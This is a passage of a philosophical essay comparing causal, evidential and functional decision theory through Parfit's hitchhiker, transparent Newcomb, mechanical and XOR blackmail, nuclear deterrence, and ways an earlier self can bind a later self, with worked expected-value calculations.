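V(pay) = 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990

V(refuse) = 0.01 × $0 + 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) = −$990,000.

A whole-plan agent therefore pays, and expects to be $979,010 better off than if she had planned to refuse.

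The driver doesn't need to be nearly this good. If his accuracy is *q*, paying is the better policy when

−1,000*q* − 1,000,000(1 − *q*) > −1,000,000*q*,

which simplifies to *q* > 1,000,000/1,999,000, or about 50.03%. With a driver who merely guesses, paying is worth −$500,500 and refusing −$500,000, so she should plan to keep her money. Once he does very slightly better than guessing, the improvement in her chance of survival is worth more than the fare.

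A single accuracy figure can be misleading if the driver makes one kind of mistake more often than the other. Let *h* be the chance that he gives a lift to somebody who would pay, and *m* the chance that he gives one to somebody who would refuse. Paying is the better policy when (*h* − *m*) × $1,000,000 is more than *h* × $1,000. If he believes only one honest traveller in ten and never believes a liar, the hitchhiker still has reason to be honest, because the expected value of paying is −$900,100 and that of refusing is −$1,000,000. If he picks everybody up, she has no such reason. The chances must also depend on her policy. A driver who trusts well-dressed people may have an excellent record, but she can't improve her chances with him by becoming honest.

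The case also works without the threat of death. If the fare is $1,000 and the driver is right 99% of the time, paying is the better policy as long as being stranded is worse than losing about $1,010, as a cold night in the desert might well be.

### The two selves do not

Backward induction starts with the self in the city, who can pay, which is worth −$1,000 to her, or keep her money, which is worth 0. Nothing she does can put her back in the desert, so she keeps the money. The self in the desert foresees this and cannot honestly say that she will pay. The driver therefore leaves her there 99% of the time, so her expected loss is $990,000.

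Both selves want the same things. The city self is glad to be alive, and she can agree that a policy of paying would have been the best one to have. But that policy is valuable because it raises the chance of reaching the city from 1% to 99%, and she is already there. If she is a person who refuses to pay, she can work out that she was lucky to be one of the rare liars whom the driver misread, but this gives her no reason to pay.

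CDT and EDT usually disagree about problems involving predictors, but here followers of both keep the money. A follower of CDT keeps it because paying now cannot cause a rescue that has already happened. A follower of EDT keeps it because she already knows she was rescued, so paying would be evidence only that she was $1,000 poorer.

If the traveller didn't know where she was, EDT and CDT would lead her to act differently. Suppose she faints before the driver decides whether to pick her up, and wakes with a bandage over her eyes. She may be in a hospital in the city or still in the desert. She can nod to authorise the payment, which will go through only if she is in the city, and the driver based his decision on a forecast of whether she would nod. A follower of EDT treats her nod as evidence that he picked her up. Nodding is worth −$10,990 to her and not nodding −$990,000, so she nods. A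 follower of CDT thinks that she has some fixed chance *r* of being in the city, whether or not she nods. Nodding costs her *r* × $1,000 on average and causes no benefit, so she keeps still. Once somebody removes the bandage and she can see that she is in the city, the follower of EDT no longer needs the nod as evidence, so she keeps her money too.

A follower of FDT pays even when she knows she is already in town. *Operationalizing FDT* explains that to do so, she has to reason as if she had forgotten the observation "I am in town", because whether she is in town depends on the decision she is now making. Otherwise, she would pay only if she had committed to paying beforehand.

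### Three claims about the traveller

People who think the traveller should pay may mean that she should arrange, while still in the desert, that she will pay later. They may mean that she should hand over the money once she is in the city. Or they may mean that if she dies because nobody could believe her, she was irrational. These claims are hard to tell apart for a whole-plan agent, because she makes only one choice and the payment and the rescue both follow from it. If she is treated as two selves, they are separate claims about different people at different times.

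Making her later self certain to pay would be worth $979,010 to the traveller in the desert, so she should take any step that achieves this and costs less, such as leaving the driver something valuable as security. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) notes that it seems strange for a follower of CDT to have to pay to have fewer options, when a rational agent should be able to ignore the bad ones. This is less strange if there are two selves, because the option to keep the money belongs to the city self, and the desert self cannot ignore it on her behalf. The desert self also cannot remove the option just by intending to pay. DiGiovanni compares such an intention to endorsing a social norm, which does not oblige anyone else to follow it.

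It does not follow that the city self should pay if nobody has bound her. DiGiovanni quotes a challenge from Carlsmith, who says that in the desert he would gladly set up a bomb to blow off his arm in the city if he didn't pay. Carlsmith asks why he shouldn't skip the bomb and just pay. But the bomb changes the later self's decision, because refusing to pay $1,000 would then lose her an arm, when otherwise it would lose her nothing.

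DiGiovanni replies with an analogy in which your mother, who values your survival as much as you do, finds you in the city with a frail and harmless driver who demands that she burn $5. To the city self, Carlsmith's question sounds like asking why your mother doesn't just burn the money. The analogy is a little unfair to Carlsmith, because the driver's decision to rescue you did not depend on what your mother would do. Suppose he picked you up because he correctly foresaw that she would burn the $5. Burning it then looks less absurd, since her willingness to do so saved your life. But you are already safe and she still gets nothing for her $5, so if she ought to burn it, the reason cannot be that it will help you.

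In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz argues that someone who has fully bound herself to take one box makes no decision when the time comes, because she has turned her later self into an automaton that executes the plan. A traveller whose earlier self had fully bound her would likewise hand over her $1,000 without making a decision, so her paying would not show that paying is the rational choice.

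On the two-self model, anyone who calls the traveller who died irrational has to identify the self who made the mistake. The city self never existed, so it could only be the desert self. If she could easily have bound herself to pay and did not, the mistake was hers. If she had no way to bind herself, she did the best she could, and her death was a misfortune. Causal decision theorists take a similar view of people who leave Newcomb's problem with only $1,000. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, David Lewis, who thought it rational to take both boxes, reports that one-boxers sometimes taunt two-boxers by asking why, if they are so smart, they aren't rich. The taunt is a good objection only if a person's rationality is measured by her results over the whole story, which defenders of the two-self model deny.

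Parfit separates the person from her acts in the opposite case, where someone behaves irrationally for good reasons. His example is Kate, a writer who cares so much about her books that she works until she collapses and becomes depressed. She believes the Self-interest Theory and thinks that only her own happiness matters to her interests, so she considers each bout of overwork irrational. But if she cared less about her books, her work would bore her and her life would be worse overall. She therefore concludes that her acts are irrational but she is not. Parfit grants that if she could stop herself by an effort of will, she would be irrational in a very weak sense. A trustworthy traveller could defend herself in the same way. By the Self-interest Theory, her payment is a mistake, but making herself into someone who would not pay would have been a worse one.

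### The same problem with two boxes

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the hitchhiker problem is equivalent to the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. In both, the later self gets something worth $1,000,000 only if a predictor expects her to give up $1,000 afterwards. The payoffs correspond as follows:

| Hitchhiker | Value | Transparent boxes | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the city and pays | −$1,000 | Sees both full, leaves the $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
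| Reaches the city and keeps her money | $0 | Sees both full, takes both | $1,001,000 |
| Dies in the desert | −$1,000,000 | Sees the second empty, takes the $1,000 | $1,000 |
| *Policy of paying* | −$10,990 | *Policy of leaving the $1,000* | $990,010 |
| *Policy of refusing* | −$990,000 | *Policy of taking both* | $11,000 |

Every value for the boxes is $1,001,000 higher than its counterpart in the desert. Adding the same amount to every outcome cannot change which policy or act is best, so the two selves disagree in the same way in both problems.

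One small difference is that an agent who finds the second box empty can still take or leave the $1,000, whereas a traveller stuck in the desert has no choice left. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for this by writing *q* for the chance that the agent takes both boxes when the second is empty. A policy of leaving the $1,000 when both are full is then worth $990,000 + $10*q*, and a policy of taking it is worth $10,010 + $990*q*. The match with the hitchhiker is exact when *q* is 1, and leaving the $1,000 is the better policy for any value of *q*.

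Even so, some philosophers feel that the traveller should pay but that the agent should take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest two explanations. Readers may picture the $1,000 left behind in the box in one story and death in the desert in the other. Or the hitchhiker story may have "moral overtones", because a traveller who refuses to pay betrays someone who saved her life. Either way, they think intuitions this sensitive to framing deserve little trust.

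Not everyone's intuitions divide like this. When Schwarz taught Newcomb's problem to undergraduates, many of those who wanted to take one box agreed after some discussion that their reasoning also applied when both boxes were transparent. They had been thinking about the advantages of being committed to taking one box, and those advantages remain when the boxes are transparent. Schwarz believes it is rational to take both transparent boxes, even though people who leave the $1,000 usually end up richer.

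Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, also replies to the complaint that followers of CDT do badly when others can predict them. He points out that a follower of CDT will cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma against her twin if she cares about her twin's sentence as much as her own. If he were designing a successful agent for a world like ours, he would build a follower of CDT who cares what happens to other people, though she would still take both boxes in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem.

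This suggests a simple account of why somebody might pay the driver and take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Suppose cheating the man who rescued her would feel as bad to the city self as losing $1,500. Paying is then worth −$1,000 to her and keeping the money −$1,500, so she pays because paying now has the better consequences. The desert self can therefore honestly promise to pay, and the driver believes her. In Newcomb's problem she owes nobody anything, so she takes the extra $1,000. Her choices are consistent, and the later self never has to act against her own preferences.

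Yudkowsky and Soares rule this out by using dollars to represent everything the agent cares about. This stipulation is legitimate, but it is hard to follow when imagining a man who has just driven you out of a desert. A commenter on Schwarz's post about binding praised the hitchhiker case because the honourable choice is also the winning one. Someone replied that real people care about integrity, morality and their reputation, which simple assumptions about utility leave out.

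### Taking away the gratitude and the promise

One can test this explanation by changing the story. Suppose a driverless car patrols the desert. It predicts with 99% accuracy whether a stranded person would burn $1,000 of her own money after reaching the city, and it picks up only those it predicts would. The traveller knows how the car works, but she makes no promise. Nobody receives the money, and nobody will ever find out what she did with it. The policy of burning the money is still worth −$10,990, and the policy of keeping it −$990,000. Once in the city, though, she is alone with the $1,000 and must decide whether to burn it.

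Many people who would gladly pay the driver would probably keep the money in this case. If that guess is right, the numbers alone do not explain why paying the driver seems so reasonable. Gratitude and promise-keeping may also matter, and changing the driver helps to separate them. Yudkowsky's selfish driver would have let the traveller die for the sake of $100, so the traveller has little cause for gratitude, but she did give him her word. A kinder driver might ask for no promise and stop for people who look as though they would send him something afterwards. The traveller would then owe him gratitude but would not break her word by keeping the money. Both cases still leave some pull towards paying, which suggests that each motive contributes to it.

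The opposite change to the boxes gives a similar result. Suppose a woman makes the prediction and fills the second box from her own savings. She needs the other $1,000 for her rent, and the agent has promised to leave it for her. Taking both boxes now seems shabby, although the sums are the same. Now suppose instead that the predictor is a machine and the agent has swallowed poison. The machine has put the antidote in the second box because it forecast that the agent would leave the $1,000. The agent's life is at stake, as in the desert, but she can see the antidote, and leaving the $1,000 seems no more sensible than in the original problem. So the moral explanation looks stronger than the suggestion that people pay the driver because death is so vivid.

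If so, people's intuitions are less erratic than Yudkowsky and Soares suppose, because they reflect a real difference in what the traveller owes. But the hitchhiker case then supports FDT less than it seems to, because most people's willingness to pay the driver is poor evidence that a purely self-interested traveller should pay him. Anyone who thinks the traveller should pay because payers get rescued must also accept that she should burn the money, and that the agent should leave the $1,000 in the box.

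Parfit examines an argument that the promise could give even a purely self-interested traveller a reason to pay. Suppose that everyone is as easy to read as the traveller is in the desert, perhaps because accurate lie detectors have become cheap. Each person would then do better if she reliably kept her promises. Suppose also that she could become reliable only by coming to believe that it is rational to keep a promise even when doing so is worse for her. The Self-interest Theory then implies that she ought to acquire this belief. She might pay a hypnotist to instil it and make her forget how she came by it. Some philosophers conclude that the belief must be justified, since the Self-interest Theory itself supports acquiring it.

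Parfit replies that this does not follow. If the Self-interest Theory is true, the new belief is false, because it contradicts the theory. If the theory is false, its support for the belief is no reason to accept the belief. He compares the hypnotised promise-keeper to a fatally ill man who pays a hypnotist to convince him that he is healthy. The belief may do the man good, but he is still ill. Parfit allows that it may be rational to keep a promise at a loss, but the traveller cannot show this by pointing out that believing it would have been useful in the desert.

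## Mechanical blackmail and other threats

When the traveller in Parfit's hitchhiker pays the $1,000, her policy of paying has already saved her life. A person with a policy of refusing blackmail has to act on it only after it has failed to protect her, and by refusing she can lose almost everything she feared losing.

### The program and the letter

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer who has information that incriminates both himself and his victim. He has written a program that will publish the information on the internet unless she sends him $1,000 within 24 hours, and he cannot stop it once it is running. Publication would cost each of them $1,000,000. He wants the money but does not want to expose himself, so he starts the program only if he predicts that she will pay. He predicts her perfectly, and she gets a letter if the program starts.

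They took the problem from Soares and Fallenstein's *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014), in which the victim is an artificial agent that trades on the stock market. An AI researcher who can read the agent's source code has written a virus that will crash the market, costing him and the agent at least $150 million each, unless the agent pays him $100 million within a day.

Before any letter arrives, the victim would like to be someone who refuses, because she will get a letter and lose $1,000 if she is going to pay, but will get no letter and lose nothing if she is going to refuse. She should therefore be willing to spend up to $1,000 on a commitment that forces her to refuse, if the blackmailer takes that commitment into account when predicting her response.

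Once she is holding the letter, she loses $1,000 if she pays and $1,000,000 if she refuses. A follower of CDT pays because the program has already started and refusing cannot change that. A follower of EDT pays because she already knows the program is running, so refusing would be no evidence that it isn't. The blackmailer can predict this by backward induction, so he sends the letter.

A whole-plan agent refuses to pay because a policy of paying is worth −$1,000 and a policy of refusing is worth $0. A follower of FDT also refuses, even with the letter in her hand. She reasons that if her decision procedure outputs "pay" when she reads such a letter, the blackmailer has foreseen this and she loses $1,000. If it outputs "refuse", he has foreseen that and never sent the letter, so she loses nothing.

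Soares and Fallenstein point out that a follower of CDT who was building an agent to send into this situation would build one that refuses to pay, but she would pay if she received the letter herself.

### How reliable the blackmailer has to be

If the blackmailer sometimes makes mistakes, refusing carries a risk. Suppose that he always threatens people who would pay, and threatens people who would refuse with probability *e*. The policies are then worth

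V(pay) = −$1,000

V(refuse) = −*e* × $1,000,000,

and refusing is better as long as *e* is below 0.1%.

| Chance that a refuser gets a letter | Policy of paying | Policy of refusing | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −$1,000 | $0 | Refuse |
| 0.011% | −$1,000 | −$110 | Refuse |
| 0.09% | −$1,000 | −$900 | Refuse |
| 0.11% | −$1,000 | −$1,100 | Pay |
| 1% | −$1,000 | −$10,000 | Pay |

Yudkowsky and Soares give the $900 figure for an error rate of 0.09% and conclude that a follower of FDT refuses to pay. They then write that she pays if the error rate is 0.011%, which contradicts their method because a lower error rate makes refusing more attractive. They probably meant 0.11%, at which a refuser loses $1,100 on average and paying is better.

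Refusing is the better policy only if the blackmailer is far more reliable than the driver in the desert needed to be. Let *h* be the chance that he threatens somebody who would pay, and *m* the chance that he threatens somebody who would refuse. Refusing costs less on average only if *m* × $1,000,000 is less than *h* × $1,000, so he must be over a thousand times as likely to threaten a payer as a refuser. If he is right 99% of the time about both, as the driver was, paying costs $990 on average and refusing costs $10,000, so the whole-plan agent pays the blackmailer as well as the driver. She plans to refuse only if the blackmailer is right more than 99.9% of the time, whereas honesty was the better policy even with a driver who was right 50.03% of the time.

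The difference arises because the refuser risks a large loss to save a small sum, the reverse of the traveller's position. A larger demand makes refusing easier to justify. In Soares and Fallenstein's example, the demand is two-thirds of the damage, and refusing is the better policy if the researcher is right more than 60% of the time.

The blackmailer's own losses also limit how often he can threaten a refuser by mistake and still profit. He gains $1,000 when he threatens a payer and loses $1,000,000 when he threatens a refuser, so he should start the program only if he is more than 99.9% sure of being paid. If half of his potential victims would refuse, he profits only if he threatens refusers less than a thousandth as often as payers. Below that same rate, refusing is the better policy. But if only one potential victim in a hundred would refuse, he can threaten refusers almost a tenth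 as often as payers and still make money, which would make refusing very expensive for them.

### What the victim can infer from the letter

If the blackmailer predicts perfectly, anyone who gets a letter can infer that she will pay. A victim who feels certain she will refuse must be wrong about something. She may change her mind before the 24 hours are up, the blackmailer may be fallible, or the letter may be a fake.

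A follower of EDT cannot calculate the value of refusing in this case, because she would have to condition on an event she gives probability zero. A follower of CDT can calculate it, but she has to imagine a perfect predictor making a mistake. If the predictor has any chance of error, neither problem arises, and she should pay according to either theory.

Suppose that the error rate is 0.09% and that, before the letter came, the victim thought she was equally likely to pay or refuse. The letter should make her 99.91% sure that she will pay. If she was instead certain that she would refuse, and still is, she learns that the blackmailer has threatened her by mistake. This happens to roughly one in 1,100 refusers, and the rest get no letter because they would refuse.

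Judged ex ante, sticking to the policy costs the refuser of blackmail about as much as it costs the traveller. The traveller who would pay reaches the city 99% of the time and gives up $1,000 there, an average of $990. The refuser gets a letter 0.09% of the time and gives up $999,000 by not paying, an average of about $899. But nearly every honest traveller pays the $1,000, and she does so after her honesty has got her rescued. Almost no refuser loses anything, and the few who do are ruined by a policy that brought them no benefit. The later self therefore has a much stronger complaint in the blackmail case.

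Soares and Fallenstein suggest viewing the refuser as acting as if she can't tell whether she is really reading the letter or is only part of the blackmailer's forecast of what she would do if she read it. The LessWrong user dxu argued similarly against Schwarz that the "you" in a blackmail problem may be hypothetical, and that your decision determines whether you are real or hypothetical. Schwarz replied that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical.

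Schwarz is right if the blackmailer forecasts by studying the victim's character, because that creates no one who could mistake herself for the victim. The suggestion is more promising if he runs a perfect simulation of her reading the letter, and the simulated reader is conscious and wants the real victim to keep her money. Even then, a follower of CDT might pay. If she is disposed to refuse, no real letter arrives, so any reader can infer that she is simulated and should refuse. If she is disposed to pay, there is one simulated reader and one real one, and she may think she is equally likely to be either. Refusing would save $1,000 if she is simulated and cost $999,000 if she is real, so she pays. Both dispositions are stable, and her reasoning doesn't guarantee that she will have the better one.

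### Schwarz's objection

Schwarz describes a simpler blackmail case. Donald has committed an indiscretion, and Stormy can demand money to keep quiet. If he refuses and exposes her, they both suffer, and he would be better off paying. She knows this, so she blackmails him. If she knew he would irrationally expose her, she would leave him alone.

Schwarz then asks what you should do if a secret would ruin you and you can keep it hidden by paying a blackmailer $1, once. He assumes the blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, and that you are certain never to face a similar situation again, so refusing would not deter other blackmailers. He thinks you would be insane not to pay. Under FDT, you should refuse, because people who refuse are less likely to face blackmail, but Schwarz cannot see how this matters to someone who is already being blackmailed and can no longer choose to avoid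 it.

FDT's advice to refuse sounds absurd because the demand is so small, but the small demand also means that a follower of FDT would often pay. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, refusing to pay $1 is the best policy only if the blackmailer is over a million times as likely to threaten payers as refusers. FDT and Schwarz would therefore agree about most blackmailers, even very reliable ones. Schwarz can restore the disagreement by making the blackmailer reliable enough, so this point limits his example but doesn't answer his objection.

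The usual answer is that refusers are rarely in this position. *A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's On Functional Decision Theory*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the advantage of paying is irrelevant because Stormy would never blackmail a follower of FDT. A commenter on Schwarz's own post went further, claiming that cases where followers of FDT do worse are logically impossible. Schwarz replied that he had meant the predictors to be fallible, which makes the cases unlikely but possible.

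The writer omnizoid made the chance explicit in a later version, which Heighn quotes in *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #1*. A blackmailer threatens one person a year, and the chance that he picks someone who would refuse is one in a googol (10^100). Heighn defends FDT by arguing that a refuser is extremely unlikely to suffer.

This is a good reason to want to be a refuser, but it doesn't answer Schwarz. He asks what the unlucky refuser should do, and the rarity of her situation doesn't make refusing any better for her. The two sides measure success differently. Schwarz accepts that purely selfish followers of FDT often do better on average across a population, partly because they face fewer threats. He would rather compare how well people do in a given decision problem, however they came to face it, and there the person who pays does better. He admits that he can't prove that his test is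 the right one, or prove from neutral premises that the victim should pay.

He also finds it odd that most of the value FDT assigns to refusing comes from situations in which no letter arrives, so the victim has nothing to refuse. This is a sensible way to value a policy of refusing, but a strange way to value the act of refusing an actual demand.

Schwarz suggests producing people who resist blackmail by changing what they want. If Donald were so proud that he would rather bring Stormy down with him than give in, refusing would be his best act even under CDT. *A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's On Functional Decision Theory* objects that this replaces the problem with an easier one, like a chess computer that beats its opponent by redefining the opening position as a win. The objection is fair if the question is what a victim with the stated preferences should do. Schwarz's suggestion is more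 useful as an account of how real people manage to refuse, but it requires much stronger feelings than the hitchhiker case does. A traveller will pay the driver if cheating him would feel worse than losing $1,000, while the victim of mechanical blackmail will refuse only if giving in would feel worse than losing $999,000.

### Bad news and old forecasts

Some letters look like blackmail but contain no threat. In a case that Yudkowsky and Soares call XOR blackmail, a woman has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and perfect predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. He writes asking for $1,000 if the house is sound and he predicts she will pay, or if it has termites and he predicts she will not. He explains this rule in the letter.

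A follower of EDT pays because, given the letter, paying is conclusive evidence that the house is sound and refusing is conclusive evidence that it is infested. But paying has no effect on whether the house is infested. If the rumour has a 10% chance of being true, a policy of refusing loses $100,000 on average, while a policy of paying loses $100,900, because a payer also hands over $1,000 whenever the house is sound. Followers of CDT and FDT both refuse. So a later self who follows EDT departs from the best plan here, while one who follows CDT agrees with it, even though the policy affects her chance of getting a letter. In a version by Soares and Fallenstein, the bad news is a company scandal with a probability of 0.4%. Paying costs $100 million and the sender writes to a payer whenever there is no scandal, so the policy of paying wastes $99.6 million on average.

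They use a third case, *retro-blackmail*, to show that an earlier self cannot always solve the problem by binding the later one. The researcher with the virus now has a copy of the agent's original source code. After he obtains it, but before he decides whether to release the virus, the agent can rewrite itself to refuse to pay. The researcher knows this, but he has to predict from the original code whether the agent will do it.

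In ordinary mechanical blackmail, a follower of CDT wants to bind herself, because the blackmailer's forecast will respond to what she does. In retro-blackmail, an agent that follows CDT sees no such benefit, because the researcher's forecast depends on the agent's old code, and nothing the agent does now can change what that code was. If the researcher has forecast that the agent will pay, the virus will be released either way, and an agent that has rewritten itself to refuse will lose $150 million instead of $100 million. The agent therefore leaves its code alone. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that, if it is certain that the researcher expects it not to rewrite itself, it would pay as much as $49 million to avoid the change. The researcher foresees that the agent will keep its old code and pay, and so releases the virus.

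Binding itself earlier would not help the agent either. Its code was written before its first day, so on a causal view its choice cannot affect a forecast based on that code. Even its earliest self would therefore not want the commitment, although a designer who followed CDT would have wanted to build it in.

Something similar could happen to a person. Suppose a blackmailer predicts a woman's behaviour from a detailed psychological profile made when she was a child. By the time she is old enough to resolve never to pay, the profile is complete. If the profile is accurate enough, it will indicate whether she makes that resolution, but making the resolution cannot change the profile.

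Choosing the best policy instead of the best act is not enough to solve retro-blackmail. Soares and Fallenstein note that an agent that picks policies by their causal effects still pays, because it treats the researcher's forecast as fixed. To refuse, the agent must also suppose, as an FDT agent does, that the researcher's model of its code would reach the same decision it reaches now. It then rewrites itself, and the researcher, who expects this, does not release the virus.

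### Threats of one's own

The blackmailer must also consider his later self. If he had to publish the information by hand after the victim refused, he would lose $1,000,000 and gain nothing, so he would not do it, and she could safely ignore him. He therefore writes a program that he cannot stop, which takes the decision away from his later self.

Parfit distinguishes such threats from warnings. Suppose I say that I will do something unless you do as I ask. This is a warning if doing it would be worse for you but not for me, and a threat if it would be worse for both of us. A self-interested person can carry out a warning without difficulty, but once a threat has failed, she has no self-interested reason to carry it out.

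Suppose that a country would lose 100 units of value if attacked and another 10 if it retaliated. Its rival will attack with a probability of 60% if it expects no retaliation and 5% if it does. A policy of not retaliating has an expected value of 0.6 × −100 = −60, and a policy of retaliating has an expected value of 0.05 × −110 = −5.5. But after an attack, the country's leaders can choose only between −110 and −100, so they do not retaliate. Kroon (1996) writes in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality* that retaliation inflicts great harm "for no useful purpose", since it comes only after deterrence has failed. The leaders are in the same position as the refuser after she has received the letter.

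Kavka's *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978) examines a moral version of this conflict. A nation can prevent a nuclear attack only by intending to retaliate, and it expects its rival to discover a bluff through leaks or spies. The attack and the retaliation would do roughly equal harm. If the attack came, the nation would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate, because retaliating would kill many millions of innocent people and might destroy the human race.

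Kavka argues that it would be right for the nation to form the intention but wrong to carry it out. A deterrent intention can prevent a catastrophe by affecting what other people do, even if no one acts on it. Other intentions usually matter only through the acts they lead to, which is why people normally assume that it is wrong to intend a wrongful act. Kavka calls deterrent intentions "self-stultifying", since a successful one prevents the circumstances in which the nation would have to carry it out.

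Kavka then argues that a rational and morally good agent cannot form this intention. She might pledge to retaliate, but this would only be an attempt to form it. To intend an act rationally, she must be moved by reasons for doing the act, and all her reasons are for having the intention. Kavka traces the difficulty to an intention being both the end of one act, forming it, and the beginning of another, carrying it out. If the agent is a series of selves, different selves perform these acts, and the earlier self may have good reason to want the intention to exist while the later self has good reason not to act on it.

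Strategists had already discussed passing control of a threat to a person who badly wants revenge or to a machine that retaliates automatically. Kavka adds that a defender can also pass control to her future selves. If nobody else is available, she may have to turn herself into someone willing to retaliate. She could enter a re-education programme, much as a lazy but ambitious student enrols at a good college hoping to pick up the other students' habits. Kavka concludes that it could be right for a good person to corrupt herself. By a similar argument, it could be wrong for someone already willing to retaliate to reform.

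One objection is that bluffing would be more likely to work. Kavka replies that the agent can bluff while she tries to change, and that if the attack would be terrible enough, even a small chance of changing is worth having. *Devil's Bargains* lists other possible reasons not to form the intention, including the risk, the damage to relations between the parties and the possibility that another method of dissuasion would work better.

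A follower of FDT could make a credible threat without corrupting herself. If she cared equally about everyone's life, and a policy of retaliating led to fewer expected deaths because her rival could predict it, she would adopt the policy and carry it out if the attack came. But she would then kill millions of people even though their deaths would no longer help anyone. This reasoning is much harder to accept here than in the blackmail case, because a victim who refuses ruins only herself and her blackmailer, while retaliation kills innocent people.

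Changing a later self is easier to defend in Parfit's armed robbery. The drug makes Parfit briefly irrational, and it also gives the robber less reason to fear that he will note the getaway car's number plate. Parfit has no gun, so he is unlikely to do much harm while he is raving. The robber sees the change and can respond to it, so the benefits are ordinary effects of taking the drug, and a follower of CDT would take it too.

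Parfit considers a more lasting change in a story about two people on a desert island who cannot deceive each other. One becomes a *threat-fulfiller*, someone who always carries out threats, and enslaves the other by threatening to blow up the island. The slave then makes himself believe that it is rational always to ignore threats, and so becomes a *threat-ignorer*. The master can see the change and has no reason to keep threatening him, so the slave is free. One day the master forgets this and threatens to blow them both up over a coconut. The former slave refuses to hand it over, and both die.

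Parfit thinks it was rational for the slave to change himself, but irrational to refuse to give up the coconut. As with the hypnotised promise-keeper, the belief was useful but false. Schwarz reaches the same verdict on the $1 demand. A follower of FDT would say that keeping the coconut was part of the policy that had ended the slavery, and that the policy was worth following even if the master occasionally made a mistake.

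They could agree on one weakness in the slave's plan, which is that the master could have threatened in advance to ignore any such change. Parfit says he was foolish not to. A policy of refusing threats helps only against people who make fewer threats when they expect a refusal. If the blackmailer had committed himself to starting the program whatever he predicted, *h* and *m* would both be 1. Refusing would then be worth −$1,000,000 and paying −$1,000, so even a whole-plan agent would pay.

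## How an earlier self can secure a later self's act

The traveller in the desert would gain $979,010 if she could guarantee that her later self would pay the driver. The blackmail victim would gain at most $1,000, the amount she would otherwise pay, by guaranteeing that her later self would refuse. She saves the full $1,000 if the blackmailer never threatens people who would refuse. If he threatens 0.09% of them, she still loses $900 on average, so the guarantee is worth only $100. If he threatens 0.1%, it is worth nothing.

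An earlier self can try to guarantee that a later self will carry out a plan by making a *binding commitment*, which removes one of the later self's options or changes its payoff. She can also resolve to carry out the plan, which uses no resources and leaves the later self's options as they were. Philosophers disagree about whether a resolution can guarantee that the later self will act as planned.

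### Removing an option

If the traveller's phone works, she can set up a bank transfer to the driver that nobody can cancel and that will go through when she reaches the city. Her later self then cannot withhold the payment, and the driver can check the transfer instead of judging from her face whether she will pay.

The blackmail victim could lock her savings in a trust that takes a month to release them, but her later self might still borrow $1,000, and she would try hard to find a lender to avoid losing $1,000,000. She has to close off every way of raising a small sum within 24 hours, whereas the traveller has to close off only one option.

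Removing an option does no good if the predictor never learns of it, or if he made his forecast beforehand, as in retro-blackmail. It also stops the later self from responding to news, so the transfer will go through even if the driver robs the traveller on the way. Bratman (2017), in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, discusses Ulysses, who blocks his own later choice by tying himself to the mast before he hears the sirens. Bratman counts this as successful self-management but not self-governance, because Ulysses does not govern himself while the sirens are calling.

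### Attaching a penalty

A penalty leaves the option open but makes it expensive. The city self loses $1,000 by paying, so she pays if keeping the money would cost her more than that. The self who holds the letter loses $1,000,000 by refusing and $1,000 plus the penalty by paying, so she refuses only if the penalty is above $999,000. If she isn't sure that anyone will enforce the penalty, it has to be larger still:

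| Chance of enforcement | City self pays if the penalty is above | Letter-holding self refuses if the penalty is above |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1,000 | $999,000 |
| 50% | $2,000 | $1,998,000 |
| 10% | $10,000 | $9,990,000 |
| 1% | $100,000 | $99,900,000 |

If a penalty works, the later self never incurs it, so the only burden is the trouble of arranging it. But she must have enough to lose for the penalty to deter her. *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka 1983) mentions some drastic penalties, such as giving everything one owns to one's least favourite political party, or hiring a hitman. If death is as bad for the blackmail victim as losing $1,000,000, even the hitman deters her from paying only if he succeeds more than 99.9% of the time.

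The later self may also be able to pay to be released from the commitment. Suppose the victim has signed a contract to give a friend $1,100,000 if she ever pays a blackmailer. When a letter arrives, the friend stands to get nothing, because the victim is going to refuse. She can offer him $500,000 to tear up the contract, and then pay the blackmailer. The friend gains $500,000, and the victim loses $501,000 instead of $1,000,000. A blackmailer who foresees this bargain will send the letter. The traveller's later self could make a similar deal over a much smaller penalty. The bomb in Carlsmith's example is more reliable, since there is nobody to bargain with.

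### Changing what the later self wants

The earlier self can also influence the later self's feelings. In DiGiovanni's examples, someone who has summoned the willpower to go to the gym may find, once there, that going home would feel worse than working out, and someone who has promised to keep a friend's secret may not want to tell it, even if she is fairly sure she would get away with it. In both cases the later self does what she prefers at the time. DiGiovanni doubts that this method would work on someone looking at two full boxes, because he struggles to imagine preparing himself so well that he would feel worse about taking both than about taking one.

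MacIntosh (2013) argues that rationality requires a change of this kind. If forming an intention would serve a person's aim but carrying it out would not, she should first replace that aim with one that would be served by both. The traveller would come to care about paying people who rescue her, and her later self would then need no special reason to follow the plan.

Changing the later self's aims can secure her act more firmly than changing only her habits. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, points out that a trustworthy person who could break a promise secretly would gain by losing her trustworthiness for just long enough to do it. If the traveller has only acquired a habit of paying, her later self has reason to drop it on the way to the cash machine, but she has no such reason if she now minds cheating people more than losing $1,000.

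A change can also do damage that the earlier self did not want. Parfit returns to his example of taking a drug to defeat the armed robber, and now supposes that the robber saw him swallow it and knows how it works. Nothing Parfit does while he is mad can then make the robber more likely to leave, but he still beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them.

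### Promising and reputation

A promise changes the later self's payoffs if she would mind breaking it or if somebody would make her suffer for it. Its effect also depends on whether the recipient would release her from it. The driver wants his $1,000, so he will not release the traveller. The blackmail victim could promise a friend that she will never pay, but a friend who cares about her will release her when the letter arrives. Kavka therefore specifies a promise to someone who would not later release the person who made it.

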